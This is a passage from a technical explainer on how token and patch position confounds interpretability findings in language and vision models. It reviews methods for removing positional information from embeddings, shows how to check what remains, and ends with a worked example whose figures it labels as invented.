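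A rank correlation detects only steady rises or falls. It could miss a feature that responds only in the middle of the text, as many do at GPT-2's input, so the figures for Gemma probably leave out some positional features. Sun and colleagues also found that very active features tend to come in pairs with almost opposite directions, each covering one half of the same line. Switching off only one of them would therefore leave half of the signal in place.

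A list of positional features can miss much of the positional information in a model, as results from vision transformers show. Mannes and colleagues found about 20 positional features among the 3,840 autoencoder features in each of four vision transformers. In their main model, zeroing the positional features lowered a probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while zeroing random features left it at 99.1%. But when they added back the part of the input that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, the probe's accuracy recovered to between 57% and 93% across the four models.

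### Position in the similarity of image features

Some of the clearest evidence of a position confound comes from image search. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) compared patches from different images in DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels. A patch on the left of one image tended to match patches on the left of another, whatever they showed. The false matches were mostly in plain backgrounds, where there is little content to outweigh position.

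*What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) measured the same bias with linear probes on microscope images of uniform materials, whose content gives almost no clue to location. The probes explained 97% of the variance in patch coordinates in DINOv3 and 86% in a small DINOv2, but only 7% in a vision transformer trained with labels and 12% in CLIP, which learns from image captions. DINOv3 had the bias even though it uses rotary encoding, a relative scheme.

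Fitting a new probe to each image shows that position can be decoded from that image's embeddings, but not that the same direction encodes position in every image. The plots of single coordinates give some evidence of a shared direction, because the same few coordinates formed gradients in very different images.

The bias caused errors when Pawlowsky and colleagues trained classifiers on a few hand-drawn labels to separate the parts of a battery material. The classifiers that used DINOv2 features missed whole classes at the centre or bottom of the image. As in the email example, labels that happen to lie in different places let the classifier use location to tell the classes apart.

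### Removing position and checking the result

Removal is attractive when a task should ignore position, but every method trades remaining position against lost content:

| Method | Position it can leave | Content it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average for each position | Effects that differ between texts | Words typical of a position |
| Project out a position subspace | Anything outside the subspace | Everything inside it |
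| Set selected coordinates to zero | Anything in other coordinates | Everything in those coordinates |
| Repeatedly remove what a linear probe finds | Nonlinear traces | More with every round |

**Subtracting the position average** is the mildest of these methods. It shifts all the hidden states at a position by the same vector, so the differences between texts at that position do not change. Every position then has the same average, so a linear regression on position explains none of the remaining variance. Positional effects that cancel in the average remain, and a nonlinear probe could still detect them.

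The average for each position should come from separate, ordinary texts. In the email sample, every sentence after token 23 is an apology, so the average at token 50 includes the 3 units that mark apologies. Subtracting that average would remove the concept along with the position.

**Projecting out a subspace** can remove effects that subtraction misses, but it also deletes any other content in those directions. Cuttano and colleagues estimate the positional subspace by passing an image of random noise through DINOv3 and taking the singular vectors of the resulting patch features. They then remove those directions from the features of real images. The same basis works for every image, and using ten simple images instead of one hardly changed the results.

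This improved matching in every DINOv3 model tested. On a test that asks for corresponding points in two images, such as the same ear on two dogs, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the distance allowed between the predicted and correct points. DINOv2 gained only 0.3 points. In outlining an object from one marked example, overlap with the correct outline rose from 54.5% to 57.6%. Averaging features over 12 flipped or distorted copies of each image gave an overlap of 56.5% and required 12 passes through the model.

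Cuttano and colleagues conclude that the removed directions hold no useful meaning, but a gain shows only that removing position helped more than losing content hurt. They remove 500 directions, almost half of the 1,024 in the large model, although they describe the position signal as low-dimensional. Many of the 500 must hold something else, and removing too many reversed the gain. The noise features also include any offset that all patches share, and removing it alone can improve similarity. Removing only that offset, and separately removing 500 random directions, would show how much of the gain comes from position.

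Cuttano and colleagues also compressed the features to a few principal components before matching. With 32 components, the corrected features were 7.8 points more accurate than the originals, and the gap narrowed to 2.8 points as the number of components grew. So position had been taking up some of the leading components. The test covers only matching. They note that position can help with other tasks, such as recognising sky, and they keep the original features for grouping patches within one image.

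*DINO-KNN* (2026) reuses this correction and then rescales each patch embedding to length 1. This makes patches comparable again, but it also amplifies the remaining noise in background patches whose embeddings were mostly positional, because the projection leaves little of them.

**Setting coordinates to zero** removes positional information only if it is concentrated in those coordinates. In BERT and RoBERTa, clipping outlier coordinates improved similarity scores, but those coordinates were mostly constant offsets. When Pawlowsky and colleagues zeroed the four most positional coordinates of the small DINOv2, the variance a probe could explain fell only from 86% to 84%. Those four stood out in the plots, but the other 380 coordinates held nearly all the same information.

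The image encoder *Franca* (2025) uses **repeated linear removal**. A linear layer followed by a sigmoid predicts each patch's row and column. The method makes the layer's two weight vectors perpendicular, removes those directions from the features, and trains a new predictor on what is left. Predictions stop getting worse within about nine rounds. Eight rounds remove at most 16 directions, and the whole correction can be folded into the last layer's weights.

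Repeated removal can delete content unnecessarily when the probe's weights differ from the direction of position. In the earlier example, with content along (1, 0) and position along (0.6, 0.8), the probe uses only the second coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves 0.6 units of position per token in the first, mixed with the content, so the next round deletes the first coordinate too, leaving nothing. Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) would remove position in one step and keep 64% of the content variance. With hundreds of coordinates, repeated removal loses much less content, but projecting out the direction of position is still preferable.

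To check the result, *Franca* sorts patches into 65,000 clusters and measures how widely each cluster spreads across the image. Many DINOv2 clusters stay in one place, and removal spreads them out. Some clusters should stay in place, however, because sky is usually at the top of an image. The published benchmark scores combine removal with further training at high resolution, so they don't isolate the effect of removal.

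Pawlowsky and colleagues went further than these edits by retraining the model. They replaced DINOv2's position vectors with ALiBi and trained the model to reproduce its old features, except for the four most positional coordinates. A probe could then no longer predict location in the microscope images. Retraining with sinusoidal vectors brought the bias back, so retraining alone was not enough to remove it. The ALiBi model did about as well as the original on standard segmentation tests, but on enlarged images it captured large objects less well and responded more to local colour and texture.

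Whatever the removal method, checking for leftover positional information requires new probes, trained after the removal and tested on new texts. The old probe will fail even if some of that information remains, because the direction it used is gone. At least one new probe should be nonlinear, and a probe trained on shuffled positions gives the chance level. To check for lost content, the analyst can remove a random subspace of the same size and compare the effects of the two removals on tasks that don't depend on position. Removing the positional subspace should hurt performance on a task that does depend on position, such as judging word order. If it doesn't, the model probably still gets positional information from another source.

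### A worked verdict

Suppose a sparse autoencoder feature is active on phrases such as "in conclusion", and an analyst labels it "summing up". In 200 essays of 600 tokens, its average activation is 5.0 in summing-up sentences and 0.5 elsewhere, a gap of 4.5. The summing-up sentences come about 300 tokens later on average. The tests give these invented results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance explained by position | 22%, with 0.5% expected by chance |
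| 300 tokens of filler before each sentence | 5.0 rises to 5.2, and 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Gap between sentences at the same positions | 4.3 |
| Classifier that sees position alone | 80% accurate |
| Steering with the whole direction | 48% of continuations sum up, compared with 5% without steering |
| Steering with the part outside the position subspace | 46% |
| Steering with the part inside it | 6% |

The 22% and the 80% could both arise because essays put their conclusions near the end, so they don't by themselves show that the feature responds to position. The filler test measures that response directly, and it is 0.2 over 300 tokens. This is about 4% of the gap, and it matches the 0.2 by which the gap shrinks when positions are equal. The steering results are consistent with this, since nearly all of the effect comes from the part of the direction outside the position subspace.

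So the feature is semantic, with a small positional part, and the analyst can keep its label for essays of this length. The result might not apply to a text of 10,000 tokens, where the same slope would add more than 6 to the activation and make ordinary sentences look like conclusions. The analyst should repeat the filler test at those positions before using the feature on texts that long.
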